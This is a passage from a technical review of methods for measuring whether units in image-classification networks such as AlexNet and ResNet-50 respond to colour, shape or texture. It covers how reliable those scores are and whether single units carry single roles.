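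To measure this for every unit, they summed the covariances of its activations between positions over all pairs of positions, then divided by the sum of the corresponding products of standard deviations. The result is 1 if the preferences are the same at every position and 0 if they are unrelated. Unit 113 scored 0.70. Scores rose clearly with depth, but the median matched or exceeded that of 39 V4 neurons only in the last convolutional layer and the three layers after it. Training affected these scores even more than it affected the curvature fit. Scores were much lower in the untrained network, although it had the same architecture, which engineers often credit with making a network insensitive to position.

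This test is stricter than some definitions of shape require. The VGG-19 "shape detector" for circular forms in the lower half of its receptive field would probably fail it. Whether such a unit counts as a shape unit depends on the definition, so researchers should state which one they use.

Between the third and fifth convolutional layers, the best-fitting units often responded to outlines in photographs. One responded to the lower border of light objects, particularly dogs' paws, and another to points at the top of things, such as wolves' ears and steeples. Pospisil and colleagues took the ten best-fitting units of each layer and compared their strongest activation for any photograph with their strongest for any white shape. The activation for photographs was about 2 times as large in the second to fourth layers, 4 to 5 times in the two layers before the output, and more than 8 times in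 the output layer. Units in the deeper layers probably also respond to colour and texture, which white shapes cannot reveal.

Also, 13% of units did not respond to any of the 362 images of white shapes. A factorial test has to treat such units as untested, because their responses have zero variance and the shares due to colour and shape are therefore undefined.

A quick way to test for texture as well is to compare how much a unit's activation varies over a set of shapes and over a separate set of textures. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) does this for computer models of V4 neurons. Its index is the difference between the two standard deviations divided by their sum, so standard deviations of 3 for shapes and 1 for textures give an index of 0.5. The result depends on how varied the two sets are. The index also cannot detect an interaction between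 shape and texture, because no test image combines a shape from one set with a texture from the other.

### Pairs of images that share one property

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, did combine the two, using photographs rather than drawings. They took photographs of single objects from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection, and repainted each in five different textures using style transfer, which gives one image the surface look of another. They then formed *shape pairs*, which show the same photograph in two textures, and *texture pairs*, which show two photographs of different kinds of object in the same texture.

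For each unit, ρ is the correlation, over many pairs, between its activations for the two images in a pair. A unit that responds only to shape has similar activations within each shape pair and unrelated activations within each texture pair.

This score is closely related to the variance split. With many shapes and textures, the correlation over shape pairs equals the share of the unit's variance due to shape, and the correlation over texture pairs equals the share due to texture. Interaction between shape and texture lowers both correlations.

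Islam and colleagues justify the use of correlations with a result about *mutual information* (MI), which is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

MI ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

For a correlation of 0.8, the bound is −½ log(0.36), so the two activations share at least 0.51 nats (0.74 bits). The bound assumes that each activation is normally distributed, which is doubtful for units whose negative values the network has replaced with zero. Islam and colleagues argue that the estimate is still good enough for comparing shape with texture, because errors should affect both alike.

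To get from correlations to a number of units, they used a method from Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. It adds up the correlations of all units in a layer to give one score s for shape and one for texture, and adds a fixed baseline score for everything else, the "residual". A formula called a *softmax* then divides the layer's N units among the three:

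N_shape = N · exp(s_shape) / (exp(s_shape) + exp(s_texture) + exp(s_baseline))

The table gives results for the last stage of several networks, which has 2,048 units in each network. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of the image.

| Network | Training images | Shape | Texture | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 349 | 692 | 1,007 |
| ResNet-50 | Stylised ImageNet | 536 | 477 | 1,035 |
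| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 371 | 661 | 1,016 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | ImageNet | 284 | 825 | 939 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | ImageNet | 276 | 841 | 931 |

As expected, the network trained on stylised ImageNet, where texture is no guide to the object, has a larger share of shape units and a smaller share of texture units. The BagNets, which cannot follow a long outline, have the smallest share of shape units, also as expected. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the shape share rises from 12.5% of the units in the first stage to 17.0% in the fifth, and the texture share falls from 42.2% to 33.8%. Training on stylised images noticeably changes only the last two stages. Islam and colleagues also tracked the counts during training and tested what remains of an object's outline when only the top-ranked shape or texture units are kept.

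### Colour counted as texture

The texture count has a serious fault for a study of colour, because units that respond to colour can raise it. According to *Preserving Color in Neural Artistic Style Transfer* (2016), the original style-transfer method copies the colours of the style image along with its brushstrokes. A photograph given the texture of brown wicker generally turns brown as well. Islam and colleagues used a later, faster method, but the way they formed the pairs doesn't separate texture from colour. Two images with the wicker texture also share its colour, so a unit that responds to brown and ignores the weave has similar activations for both and raises the texture score.

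Islam and colleagues place colour in the residual, together with lighting, but with their pairs, much of it probably counts as texture. When they compared their texture counts with those of Network Dissection, they also counted its colour detectors as texture detectors. The 692 is therefore better read as a score for "texture or colour".

The shape score also measures more than shape. Islam and colleagues define shape as an object's silhouette, but the two images in a shape pair come from the same photograph, so they also share the background, the contours inside the object and the position of everything in the picture. A unit that responds to a horizon could therefore raise the score.

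Both problems have remedies. *Preserving Color in Neural Artistic Style Transfer* describes how to transfer only the pattern of light and dark while keeping the photograph's colours. *Controlling Perceptual Factors in Neural Style Transfer* (2016) treats colour as largely independent of other aspects of style, so it would be practical to make a third kind of pair that shares only colour.

Esser and colleagues used colour pairs in their original study, on handwritten digits printed in different colours. They compared a 64-number layer from each of two networks. In an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, the method assigned 12 of the numbers to the digit and 19 to the colour. In a classifier trained to name the digit, it assigned 22 to the digit and 11 to the colour. This is the closest the method has come to a direct comparison of colour and shape, though a digit's identity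 is not quite the same as its shape, since people write a 7 in more than one way.

### What a count of 349 shape units means

The method estimates that ResNet-50 has 349 shape units but cannot identify them, because it does not classify individual units. It computes two scores for the whole layer and uses them to calculate how many units to assign to shape. The formula could return 349 even if all 2,048 units had the same near-zero shape correlation.

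The published formula also needs a correction to produce such numbers. It uses sums of correlations as scores and the number of units as the baseline, so with 2,048 units, an average texture correlation of 0.6 would give a score of 1,229 against a baseline of 2,048. The softmax would then assign practically every unit to the residual. The counts make sense if the scores and the baseline are divided by the number of units, which turns the sums into averages and the baseline into 1. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), which applies the method to video, gives a baseline of 1.

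On that reading, one can calculate the average correlations from the counts. For the ordinary ResNet-50 they are 0.62 for texture and −0.06 for shape, so its 349 shape units correspond to an average shape correlation of about zero. For the ResNet-50 trained on stylised images they are 0.23 for texture and 0.34 for shape.

The softmax assigns many units to every factor, even one with zero correlation. In a layer of 2,048 units with no correlation in either kind of pair, shape and texture would still get 434 units each. This probably explains why the BagNet with 9-pixel patches has 276 shape units, although none of its units can detect an outline larger than its patch. It is also consistent with the result for the classifier that Esser and colleagues describe as colour-invariant. Its colour score of 11 out of 64 is about what the formula returns when the colour correlation is zero.

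The slightly negative value for shape probably comes from using only five textures. The members of a shape pair always have different textures, so at most one can have the texture a unit prefers. For a unit that responds to texture alone, the expected correlation over shape pairs is therefore −1/4, not 0. As a result, a layer that responds strongly to texture gets a lower shape score for a reason unrelated to shape.

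The three shares must also add up to the whole layer, so the shape count can rise when only the texture correlation has changed. If the average texture correlation of the ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 0.62 to 0.23 and its shape correlation stayed at −0.06, its shape count would rise from 349 to 392. The actual rise to 536 after training on stylised images is much larger, so most of it reflects a stronger response to shape. This is much less certain for smaller differences, such as the 22 units between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152.

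Islam and colleagues concede that the absolute numbers depend on the choice of baseline and on the softmax, and they recommend the method for comparing networks. For questions about individual units, the correlations themselves are more useful than the counts. Kowal and colleagues used the correlations to classify units in video networks, where the two properties were the appearance of single frames and the changes from frame to frame. They assigned a unit to a property if its correlation was above 0.5 for that property and below 0.5 for the other. They called units above 0.5 on both "joint" and units below 0.5 on both "residual".

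The same rule would work for colour and shape, but with a factorial set of images it could never classify a unit as joint, because the colour and shape shares of a unit's variance cannot both exceed 0.5. Kowal and colleagues could find joint units because both of their kinds of pairs came from the same video and so had more in common than the property in question. In a factorial design, a unit that responds only to red circles would have both shares below 0.5 and be classed as residual, together with units that respond to neither colour nor shape. Its interaction share would distinguish it from those units.

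### Brightness, area and position

A factorial design separates colour from shape only if nothing else changes with them, and brightness usually does. If the red shapes are brighter than the green ones, a unit that responds only to brightness gets a large colour share. Taylor and Xu therefore gave all their images the same average brightness and strength of colour.

However, Taylor and Xu had to choose a definition of brightness. People see pure green as much brighter than pure red, so a green that looks as bright as a given red has lower pixel values. A filter that adds up the three colour channels would respond less to that green and would seem to prefer red. They repeated their test with a second definition, the plain average of the red, green and blue values, and got similar results. Neither definition suits every unit, since each filter weights the channels differently, so a small colour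 share may still be an effect of brightness. Running the shapes at two or three brightness levels would show how much a unit depends on brightness. In AlexNet, Pospisil and colleagues found that dimming their white shapes to about 40% made little difference to the range of responses, because the network rescales its activations after the early layers.

Area matters most when the score uses a unit's mean activation. Suppose a unit responds only to red, and the circle covers twice the area of the square. Its mean activations might then be 4 for the red circle, 2 for the red square and 0 for both green shapes. The variance split gives 82% colour, 9% shape and 9% interaction, although the unit does not respond to shape. Using the maximum activation instead of the mean removes most of this error.

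Even when their areas are equal, a square has an outline about 13% longer than a circle's, so a unit that responds to edges of any kind will have a somewhat higher mean response to the square. Taylor and Xu addressed the problem of area with a second set of images, in which the forms differed only in the angle of a bar of fixed size. The interaction between colour and form still grew with depth.

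Testing at several positions is necessary because of units like unit 113 in AlexNet, whose apparent preference for a shape changed when the shape moved by 13 pixels. The test works only on the activation at one fixed place in the map. The maximum over the whole map hardly changes when a shape moves, because the same filter is applied everywhere, so almost every unit would pass if that were used instead. A researcher can include position as a third factor alongside colour and shape. If a unit's preference for circles reverses from one position to the next, the reversal is counted as an interaction between shape and position, and the shape share stays small.

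Deep units that respond weakly to plain shapes can be tested with photographs instead. Kihara and colleagues rotated the hues of whole ImageNet photographs through a range of angles, and the accuracy of their ordinarily trained ResNet-34 dropped sharply at some angles. A unit's activations for every photograph at every angle form a complete table, which can be split into a hue part, a photograph part and an interaction. The hue part means the same as before, but the photograph part combines outline, texture, lighting and background, so it does not isolate shape.

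## How far different scores agree and how much error they carry

Two reasonable formulas can give the same unit very different scores. The clearest evidence concerns object classes rather than colours. It comes from random samples of AlexNet units in the last convolutional layer and the next two layers, fc6 and fc7, tested on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classifies correctly. Each fc6 or fc7 unit receives input from the whole image and has a single activation instead of a map.

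### Four measures of the same units

The following measures all describe how selective a unit is for a class A, such as monarch butterflies:

- *Precision* is the share of class A among the 60 images that excite the unit most. If 50 of them show lamps, the precision for lamps is 50/60, or 0.83. Some researchers call a unit an object detector if its precision exceeds 0.75.
- The *class-conditional mean index* is (μA − μnotA) / (μA + μnotA), where μA is the unit's mean activation for images of class A and μnotA is its mean for all other images.
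- *Recall at perfect precision* is the share of class A's images that excite the unit more than any image from another class does.
- *Informedness* is recall + specificity − 1 at a given threshold. Recall is the share of class A's images above the threshold, and specificity is the share of all other images below it. The maximum over all thresholds is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for a unit that ignores the class.

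Of 2,239 units in fc7, 1,487 have a mean index above 0.9, but only 14 have a precision above 0.9. One fc7 unit for monarch butterflies has a precision of 0.97, but its recall at perfect precision is only 0.08, meaning that at least one photograph of something else activates it more strongly than 92% of the butterfly photographs do. No other unit in the sample has a higher recall at perfect precision.

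A unit in fc6 shows how the scores can differ. Its precision for monarch butterflies is 0.98, its mean index is 0.92 and its informedness is 0.82. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, but these are only 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the set. Another 72 monarch photographs do not activate the unit at all, and the rest are spread across the range in between. Precision is calculated from the top 60 photographs alone, while informedness takes the whole range into account.

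Many units have a high mean index largely because most units output 0 for most images. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for one in ten images of a class, 10 for one in 200 images outside it, and 0 for the rest. Its mean output is 1 for the class and 0.05 for the other images, so its index is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90, even though it outputs 0 for nine-tenths of the class.

The measures can also disagree about which class a unit prefers. For one unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people saw dogs in computer-generated images that strongly activate it. The photograph that activates it most shows a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation is "monitor". For units in this layer, the class with the highest mean activation never matched the object people saw in the generated images, though people consistently saw an object for only about eleven units.

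Network Dissection, which scores the overlap between a unit's strongest activations and labelled pixels, does not settle these disagreements. In three networks, the units with the best overlap scores for "bus" have precisions for buses of 0, 0.27 and 0.53, and mean indices of 0.52, 0.55 and 0.82, respectively. Part of the difference may come from the images, because the overlap scores use Broden and the other two measures use ImageNet.

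### Rare classes and common colours

Judging by their reported "false alarm rates", none of these units seems to detect anything. The rate is above 99% even for the unit with the highest informedness (0.91, for monarch butterflies), and it is at least 96% for every unit in the sample.

The false alarm rate usually means the share of images from other classes that exceed the threshold. An informedness of 0.91 means this share is at most 9%. The 99% is instead the share of above-threshold images that come from other classes, which depends heavily on how rare the class is. For example, monarchs make up 0.17% of the photographs. If a detector finds 99% of them and wrongly responds to 1% of the other 720,295 photographs, it picks out 1,229 monarchs and 7,203 other photographs, so 85% of its responses are wrong.

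The table shows the share of wrong responses for three detectors, first for monarchs and then for a colour that makes up 9% of the test items. On average, a colour makes up roughly the same share of Broden's pixels.

| Recall | Share of other items above threshold | Wrong responses, monarchs | Wrong responses, colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 96% | 30% |
| 99% | 1% | 85% | 9% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 37% | 1% |

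The detector in the first row has an informedness of 0.91, the same as the best AlexNet unit. A share of 96% is therefore about what one should expect from a fairly good butterfly detector. (The reported 99% can't be exactly right. With an informedness of 0.91, the share can reach at most 98.1%.)

If 91% of the items above a colour unit's threshold have the wrong colour, the unit does no better than one that ignores colour, because 91% of all items have the wrong colour.

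With whole photographs, the error goes in the opposite direction. Broden has around 60,000 images, and Zhou and colleagues count an average of 59,250 for each colour label and 491 for each object label. Almost every photograph contains a few red pixels, so nearly all of any unit's top 60 images will contain red, and its precision for "contains red" will be close to 1. Precision for a colour is informative only if the researcher counts pixels or uses images of a single colour, and compares the result with how common the colour is.

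### Sanity checks on the measures

A good measure should give a lower score when the label gets worse. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures for this in two ways. In the *missing labels test*, they removed a unit's correct label from a random half of the images that had it, which imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "dog" for a unit that responds to all pets. In the *extra labels test*, they added the label to random images until twice as many had it, which imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for the same unit. A measure passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests, on real units and on simulated units that matched their label perfectly.

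The table shows how often the score fell for real units in vision and language models.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision over the top images | 98.7% | 0% | fails |
| Informedness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 64.2% | 99.5% | fails |
| μA − μnotA | 59.8% | 99.3% | fails |
| Correlation, on top images plus a random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | fails |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | passes |
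| Correlation, on all images | 99.4% | 99.9% | passes |

Only three other measures passed: the F1 score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. (Oikarinen and colleagues use "recall" for what the table calls precision, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activation and not the other way round.)

Precision fails the extra labels test because it is calculated only from the top group of images. If a unit responds only to red mushrooms, all its top images are red, so the label "red" gets a perfect score even though the unit does not respond to other red objects, such as fire engines.

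Informedness fails the missing labels test because the class is rare, which is also why the butterfly detectors looked bad. Suppose a unit responds to all 1,241 monarchs and nothing else. If half of the monarchs lose their label, the unit still responds to every labelled image, and the 620 unlabelled monarchs are few compared with the 720,000 other photographs. Informedness therefore falls only from 1 to 0.999. The mean index, which was not among the 18 measures, has the same weakness and falls from 1 to 0.998 in this example.

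These failures matter less for colours. If red is one of four equally common colours and half of the red images lose their label, the informedness of a perfect red unit falls from 1 to 0.86. Oikarinen and colleagues found that when a concept appears in more than 10% of the inputs, every measure except precision over the top images passes the extra labels test. Precision is therefore the measure to avoid for colour too, but most scores based on natural images also depend on a unit's top images.

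Passing the tests is a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on units whose role is known, such as final-layer units, which each stand for one class. They scored each measure on how well it ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation on all images scored 0.88, intersection over union 0.81 and precision over the top images 0.67. They suggest that measures with a cut-off do worse because they discard information and no single cut-off suits every unit.

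To measure a unit's response to colour, one can correlate its activations with a label that is 1 for red images and 0 for all others. In a factorial design with two colours, the square of this correlation equals colour's share of the unit's variance. The variance split therefore uses the same information as correlation, which is one of the measures that passed.

### Do people accept the labels?

Zhou and colleagues used human judgement as another check. They showed raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, fifteen images with the patches that most activated a unit, and a word or phrase as a label. The raters voted on whether the label described most of the patches, without knowing whether it came from Network Dissection or a person. The table gives the share of positive votes for colour units in an AlexNet trained on scenes.

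| Layer | Colour units | Network Dissection's label | Label written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 44% | 92% |
| 2 | 45 | 53% | 80% |
| 3 | 44 | 55% | 82% |
| 4 | 19 | 42% | 84% |
| 5 | 12 | 67% | 100% |

Over all 156 units, this comes to 51% for Network Dissection and 85% for people. The comparison favours the human labels because it includes only units whose human-written descriptions raters had already accepted. Network Dissection may also have given some of these units a non-colour label, such as "sky" for a unit that people described as blue. Even so, many colour roles taken directly from the program will probably look wrong to a person. The better result in layer five means little because it comes from only 12 units.

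Acceptance by raters is also limited evidence for a label, because the raters saw only top patches. Their votes measure a form of precision and cannot reveal a label that is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead used raters to estimate the correlation between a label and a unit's activations over the whole ImageNet validation set. They tested labels from five automatic methods on 100 units in the last block of ResNet-50, and the best method reached an average correlation of only 0.21. Network Dissection was not among the five. Its labels were scored in an automated test, where a program decided which images fitted each label, and had an average correlation of 0.12, which accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in a unit's activations.

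Some of this weakness comes from the raters, who gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. For a class with 50 photographs among 50,000, a 13% error rate would produce about 6,500 false positives and 44 true positives. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced this problem by showing raters the most informative images and combining their votes with a program's estimate. Correlations were also low in the test without raters, so rater error cannot be the whole explanation.

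Two studies from 2026 tested labels on new images and found that some described their units poorly. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, describe a unit in ResNet-18 whose top images suggested two labels, one for a curly, dense coat and one for small, round whiskers. New images of the first concept activated the unit at a rate of 0.98, but those of the second did so at a rate of only 0.26. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) counts a label as confirmed if at least 80% of new images of the concept activate the unit. One unit with a confirmed label, for snowy mountains, responds to 95% of such images but also to 53% of other images, so its informedness is only 0.42.

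Freiesleben (2023) reviews research of this kind in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* and concludes that units often respond only weakly to the concepts researchers assign to them. That seems right for object labels. It is less certain for colour, because the low correlations come from a late layer with few colour units and from labels that are mostly objects.

### Where the error comes from

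Scores disagree partly because they measure different things. The rest of the disagreement is error, meaning the same formula would give a different result with other, equally suitable images.

*Network Dissection* can give a unit a different role when only the image collection changes. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compares the labels of 123 units on two collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The two labels were very different for 69 of the units. Only 7 of those 69 passed the detection threshold for both labels, so units that respond to two things probably explain few of the differences.

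The label a unit receives can be unstable even when all the images come from one collection. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew 100 random samples from the same image set, each as large as the original but with some images repeated and others missing, and ran Network Dissection on each sample. In ResNet-50, a unit's most frequent label came up in 79.2% of the runs on average. In ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, the figure was 27.8%, and it took about seven labels per unit to cover 90% of the runs. This method measures only the variation caused by random sampling, so it cannot detect a flaw in the whole collection, such as too few blue objects.

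**Picking the best label after looking.** The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Yan and colleagues derive how large the error can be when a researcher scores every label in a list on n images and keeps the best. For accuracy, the share of images on which the label and the unit agree, the error of every score in the list stays, with a probability of at least 95%, below

√( log(2C / 0.05) / 2n )

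where C is the number of labels. With 100 images, the limit is 0.14 for a single label chosen in advance, 0.17 for the eleven colour names and 0.23 for all 1,197 labels in Broden. With 10,000 images, each limit is a tenth as large. For measures such as recall, n counts only the images that have the label, so a rare label needs a much larger collection.

The same bias occurs with hues. Suppose a unit's response does not depend on colour, its activations have a standard deviation of 1, and a researcher shows it ten images in each of twelve colours. The averages for the colours will differ by chance, and the highest will typically be about 0.5 above the overall mean, so the unit will appear selective for that colour. Using one set of images to choose the colour and another to measure the selectivity removes this bias.

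Chance also inflates the variance split. With 12 colours and 50 shapes, a unit whose activations are unrelated to either still gets, on average, a colour share of 11/599, or 1.8%, and a shape share of 49/599, or 8.2%. The shape share is larger only because there are more shapes, so a researcher should subtract these amounts before comparing the two shares.

When a cut-off decides whether a unit is classed as a colour unit, a small error in its score can change its assigned role. Suppose an index has a typical error of 0.05 and the cut-off for a colour unit is 0.40. A unit whose true score is 0.42 will fall below the cut-off about a third of the time. Reporting the score itself avoids this, as does leaving units near the cut-off unclassified.

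Scores for nearly silent units carry almost no information. If a unit responds to only one image in a thousand and that image is red, its mean index for red is 1, the maximum, but a different set of images might have contained a green one that activated it instead. Setting a minimum number of activating images in advance excludes such units.

A unit's colour preference can depend on whether it is scored by the maximum or the mean of its activation map. Suppose the map has 100 positions. A small red badge produces an activation of 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere, while a green lawn produces 1 everywhere. The maximum is higher for the red badge (10 against 1), but the mean is higher for the green lawn (1 against 0.1). Both measures are valid, but the better choice is usually the one that matches what the network does next. ResNet-50 averages each map in its last block before classifying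 the image, so the mean is appropriate there. AlexNet passes on local maximums after most of its convolutional layers, which is closer to using the maximum.

### Scoring twice

A simple way to estimate the error of any index is to divide the images into two halves at random, score every unit separately on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. This correlation, r, is the *split-half reliability*. It is too pessimistic for the full set, because each half contains only half the images. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

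reliability of the full set = 2r / (1 + r)

Suppose a layer has 200 units and their colour scores on the two halves have a correlation of 0.60. The reliability of the full set is then 1.20/1.60, or 0.75, so about three-quarters of the variation in scores between units reflects real differences and a quarter is error.

The typical error of one unit's score is the standard deviation of the scores across units multiplied by √(1 − reliability). If the standard deviation is 0.20 and the reliability is 0.75, the error is 0.20 × √0.25, or 0.10. A unit with a score of 0.45 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 0.25 to 0.65, so we can't tell from a cut-off of 0.40 whether it is a colour unit. For the difference between two units with independent errors, the typical error is √2 times as large, or 0.14. A similar calculation shows how large a change between two checkpoints must be before it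 is distinguishable from measurement error.

The researcher can use the general form of the formula to work out how many images a target reliability requires. If r is the correlation between the two halves of the image set, a set k times the size of one half has a reliability of k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r). When r is 0.60, a reliability of 0.90 requires six times as many images as in one half, or three times the full set.

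Reliability also limits how closely two indices can agree. Suppose an angle score and a grey-comparison score have a correlation of 0.60 across units, with reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.80. Even if both measured the same property, error would limit their correlation to about √(0.75 × 0.80), or 0.77. Dividing 0.60 by 0.77 gives an estimated correlation of 0.77 between the error-free scores. The indices would agree fairly well but would not be interchangeable.

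A few precautions keep the estimate honest:

- For scores based on top crops, the researcher should split the photographs first and find each unit's top crops separately in each half. Dividing an existing list of top crops makes the halves too similar.
- In a factorial design, each half should contain every colour but different shapes, or several versions of every shape, so that neither half lacks part of the comparison.
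- Units that are silent for all images should be left out, because they can get the same score of zero in both halves and make the index look more reliable than it is.

The formula assumes that the two halves are equally noisy and that the full score behaves like an average of the two. These assumptions are reasonable for a mean or a correlation, but less so for a score that depends on a few extreme images.

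Splitting the images in half cannot reveal an error that both halves share, such as a difference in brightness between the red and green images.

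## Whether one unit has one role

The scores so far all rest on the assumption that it makes sense to score single units. A layer with 256 units can be pictured as a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit. Colour could lie along a direction that combines many units instead of along one axis, and then scores for single units would miss it. A single unit could also respond to several unrelated things, and then one label would leave out much of what it does.

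### Colour and shape along mixed directions

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and a researcher scores them on circles and squares in red and green.

| | Red circle | Red square | Green circle | Green square | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Unit B | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| A + B | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| A − B | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 | 0% | 100% |

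Suppose two units each respond to both colour and shape, but the sum of their responses depends only on colour and the difference only on shape. A filter in the next layer can compute either the sum or the difference, so the layer has the same information as one with a pure colour unit and a pure shape unit.

Colour is also more than one quantity. According to *the world inside neural networks*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, colours in image models lie on smooth surfaces ordered by hue, saturation and lightness. Hues form a circle, which takes at least two axes to describe. A rotation that mixes two colour units produces two colour units with new preferred hues. A unit loses its colour role only if the rotation also mixes in something other than colour, so the label "colour" holds under more rotations than the label "orange".

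Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used it to argue that single neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by placing them along directions that are almost at right angles, so they overlap slightly. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Units A and B are an example of one of them, because they represent only two properties, along directions exactly at right angles.

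### Rotating the units of AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues tested whether single units match recognisable concepts better than random combinations of units do. They took the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer, in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and multiplied their activations by a random rotation matrix. This produced 256 new "units", each a weighted sum of all the old ones. They then ran Network Dissection on both sets and counted the unique detectors, meaning the different labels that at least one unit matched. The rotated set had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. When they applied only part of the rotation, the count fell further as the rotation grew.

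The rotation loses no information, because the inverse matrix restores the original activations exactly. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network could still use the rotated layer. They froze the convolutional layers of a similar AlexNet and retrained the layers above them from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

If concepts lay along arbitrary directions, a random new set of axes should match about as many labels as the original axes. The 80% drop is therefore good evidence that training tends to line up concepts with single units. A plausible reason is that most networks set negative sums to zero separately for each unit, which treats the axes differently from every other direction.

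Random directions are a weak comparison, though, because each new unit mixes many old ones. The squares of its 256 weights add up to 1, so even the largest weight is typically about 0.19. If the old units are uncorrelated and equally variable, none of them usually contributes more than about 4% of a new unit's variance. A direction chosen to fit colour might still do better than the best single unit.

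The test also cannot show that each unit has only one role, because Network Dissection keeps only a unit's best label. Its results mainly concern objects, because this layer has far more object units than colour units.

A researcher could repeat the test for colour and shape by measuring how much of the variance in each real unit and each rotated unit comes from colour and how much from shape. A rotation changes how the layer's colour variance is divided among units, but not its total. Suppose a layer has 64 pure colour units and 192 pure shape units, all uncorrelated and equally variable. After a random rotation, colour would account for between 17% and 33% of the variance in nearly every unit. If colour's share varies much more across the real units than across the rotated ones, colour and shape are concentrated in single units, and it makes sense to score units individually.

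### Batch normalisation

*Batch normalisation* rescales each unit's activations during training, using their mean and standard deviation over a batch of images. When Zhou and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of their AlexNet, the number of detectors fell significantly. Accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%. When they retrained the network without batch normalisation from different starting weights, the number of detectors changed little, so chance probably does not explain the fall.

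They suggest that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, which lets the network rotate its axes easily during training, with an effect like that of the random rotation. This is an intuition they did not test, and it fits only loosely, because batch normalisation rescales each unit separately and does not remove the correlations between units as full whitening would.

Networks with batch normalisation can still have many detectors. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, which both use it, had more unique detectors than AlexNet, although their last layers also have many more units. If one network has fewer colour units than another, it may have spread colour information over more units. Training a classifier on the whole layer can show whether that information is still there.

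### Splitting units with a sparse autoencoder

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations by adding together a few directions from a long list. Training penalises it for using many directions at once, so each direction, called a feature, tends to match one recurring pattern.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as the layer had units. Earlier researchers had found units that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, but they had found no unit for some orientations. Gorton tested the new features on drawn curves of many orientations and radii, and some features responded to curves at the missing orientations. The layer could therefore detect curves that no single unit was tuned to, which a count of curve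 units would have missed.

Gorton also found units that split into more specific features. One unit, which responded most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a feature for boundaries in general and another for boundaries with fur. Unit 44 in the second convolutional layer, which earlier researchers had been unable to classify, split into features for brightness gradients at several orientations, for colour contrast and for complex striped patterns. This is close to a unit that mixes colour and shape, because any single label for unit 44 would leave out either its response to colour or its response to light and dark.

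How a unit splits depends partly on the settings of the autoencoder. A unit that responds to curves at two very different orientations split into three features, one for each curve and one for both. When Gorton raised the penalty, the double feature weakened and the single ones grew stronger. Gorton suspected that the double feature was a failure of the method. That may be right, but how mixed the unit looks still depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. Gorton presented these cases as examples and did not measure how common they are.

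### The case for single units in 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revived the case for interpreting single units. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who helped develop the idea of superposition, now argues that it was the wrong explanation for the mixed units in InceptionV1.

The essay's most quoted figure comes from preliminary audits of a language model, Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. The essay contrasts it with the 1.7% of neurons that an OpenAI project found interpretable in 2023, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not comparable.

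The essay's work on InceptionV1 is more relevant to colour and shape. In the original network, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata changed the architecture but kept its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the last layer's units became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars of many kinds, but did not combine unrelated things.

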